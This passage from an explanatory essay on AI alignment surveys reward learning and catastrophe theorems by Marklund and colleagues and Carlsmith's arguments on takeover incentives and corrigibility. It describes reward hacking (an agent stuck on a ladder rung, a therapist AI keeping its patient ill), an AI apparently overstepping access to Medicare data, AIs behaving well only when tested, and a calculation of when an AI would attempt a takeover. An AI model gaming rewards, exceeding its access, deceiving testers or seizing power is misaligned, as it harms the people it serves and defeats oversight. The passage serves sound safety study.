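Marklund and colleagues also show how the mistake can arise. People often judge a situation by where it is likely to lead, but a common reward-learning method assumes they judge only what has happened so far. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the data are unlimited and link all the states, the method learns value instead of reward. In the three-state model, this leads to the worst result for almost any M above 1.

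The model is so sensitive because the best state is hard to revisit, while a state that is unpleasant in itself but leads to the best one is easy to stay in. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. A hypothetical AI therapist might keep asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to spend one minute resisting the urge to wash, because a cured patient would bring no further reward.

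The theorem covers only the three-state example, and according to the paper, its definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems. The therapist example also shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. The therapist's owner would probably notice that no patients recovered and fix the problem, though the next version might get stuck on a different step.

### How much a designer would have to specify

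A year later, the same three researchers made a more ambitious claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a very capable agent maximises an arbitrary objective. This baseline is usually much lower, because such an agent may change the world beyond recognition. An average result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines, so a harmless failure like the robot's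 does not count.

Theorem 1 gives the least information about human values that an objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL( T ‖ b )

Here a is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. T is the threshold, and b is slightly above the lower baseline. The KL term is the divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities T and b, and it is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If her favourite turns out to be impossible, the agent moves to the next one on its list, so a long list has to be right.

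With T = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. One person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would provide far too little information. But ordinary text also conveys information about what people want, and half a gigabyte is not much text for a developer to collect. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for an AI that maintains a company's software, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The strength of the conclusion depends on such guesses.

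It also assumes that we can learn nothing about which outcomes are good from knowing which are possible, and nothing about one outcome's value from knowing the value of any other. The second assumption rules out learning from examples, which Grace's objection relies on.

Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group are equally good, and the agent knows which group each belongs to. The bound then depends on the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable and a group has 1,000 outcomes. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the bound falls from about 4,000 bits to about 6. If they are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound stays at about 4,000 bits. The paper bases its argument on the second case, because similar outcomes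 should be about equally attainable. But a power grid can keep the lights on in very many ways, and its operator may not mind which one happens.

A third theorem, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", concerns limited capability. The agent starts from the best policies available without any knowledge and is penalised, by KL divergence, for moving away from them. If some of those policies may be better than others in the real world, then for any limit on information, however low, some objective within that limit, optimised at some strength, does better than the uninformed baseline. Roughly, if the objective favours better policies on average, the first small step towards it produces a gain proportional to the step's size, while the harm from going too far starts at zero but grows faster than the gain.

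This theorem shows that a useful combination exists, so a designer who knows little about human values could get some benefit without a perfect specification. It doesn't show how to find that combination or how large the gain is, and it doesn't prove that every flawed objective has a safe and useful level of optimisation.

All of this applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. The theorems don't cover an agent that keeps learning about people's preferences as it works, and Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods has the same limit. Both results assume the second and fourth premises in order to support the third.

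### Before and after a takeover

The fourth premise fails if people can correct the system, but correction has limits even when the system does not resist. In the classic version of the argument, a powerful AI does resist, because taking over the world would help it achieve almost any long-term aim. Carlsmith argues that value fragility mostly does not explain this resistance.

Suppose an AI could take over easily and in many ways. Even if a future run by people gave it 99% of what it wanted, it would gain the last 1% by taking control. An AI with exactly the right long-term values would have a similar reason to take over, since people would probably run the world less well than it could. The two takeovers would differ in their results, so on this view value fragility explains why a takeover would be bad, not why an AI would attempt one.

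How much an AI values a future run by people matters more to whether it attempts a takeover when the attempt might fail. Suppose the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and a future run by people at h. If nothing else restrains it, an attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is greater than h. An AI that expects h to be 0.99 would therefore need to be more than 99% sure of success. If it expects h to be 0.01, a 2% chance is enough. If values are fragile in both directions, a future that people have optimised for themselves may be almost worthless to the AI, so it would have little to lose by trying. People could reduce this danger by credibly promising to give some weight to what AI systems want.

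An AI that cared even a little about what people want might leave them well off. But it is uncertain whether training produces such concern, or produces it in a form that people would recognise.

### How human-like must safe motives be?

In his later essay, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith accepts much of their case. He grants that if an AI optimises long-term aims extremely hard, and those aims are even slightly wrong, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also thinks it plausible that current methods produce AI systems with strange, inhuman motives. But he denies that this makes disaster inevitable, because developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, not one they could trust to run the universe.

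That refusal concerns actions, not distant outcomes. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI may be dishonest in some peculiar cases. But this doesn't mean it would lie to take over the world, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty need not disagree about fraud. People who won't lie use honesty to rule out some actions, then choose among the rest on other grounds. They don't search for the most honest action conceivable, so their concept of honesty comes under much less optimisation pressure.

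Carlsmith therefore separates the fragility of value from what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. Corrigibility would be fragile if a slightly wrong rule for accepting correction usually led to a catastrophic grab for power, even in an AI that had behaved well in every test. He has seen no comparable argument for this, and he thinks the book too often treats proof that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly as proof that they will generalise disastrously.

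He acknowledges that his alternative also has difficulties. Companies will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as profits over ten years. A strong optimiser will look for ways around any rule that limits it. If the rule forbids lying, the system may find a plan that misleads people without technically lying. If developers give the rule too little weight, a large enough gain will override it, and if they give it too much, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. An AI might also behave well only because it detects that people are testing it.

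He is optimistic partly because AI systems have behaved well in situations unlike their training. He thinks that if future systems follow instructions about as reliably as chatbots did when he wrote, people could get a great deal of help from them, including with making their successors safe.

The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare access, both in 2026, make the record he relied on look less reassuring. But they differ from the threat in the book, because the Medicare model was apparently trying to answer a research question, not pursuing a strange long-term aim of its own.

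The hardest step is moving from tests where an AI has no real chance to seize power to situations where it has one. Carlsmith thinks developers could make this step smaller by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no such chance, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. He still calls relying on powerful systems with alien motives extremely dangerous, and wants early AI systems to help people find a way to avoid relying on them.
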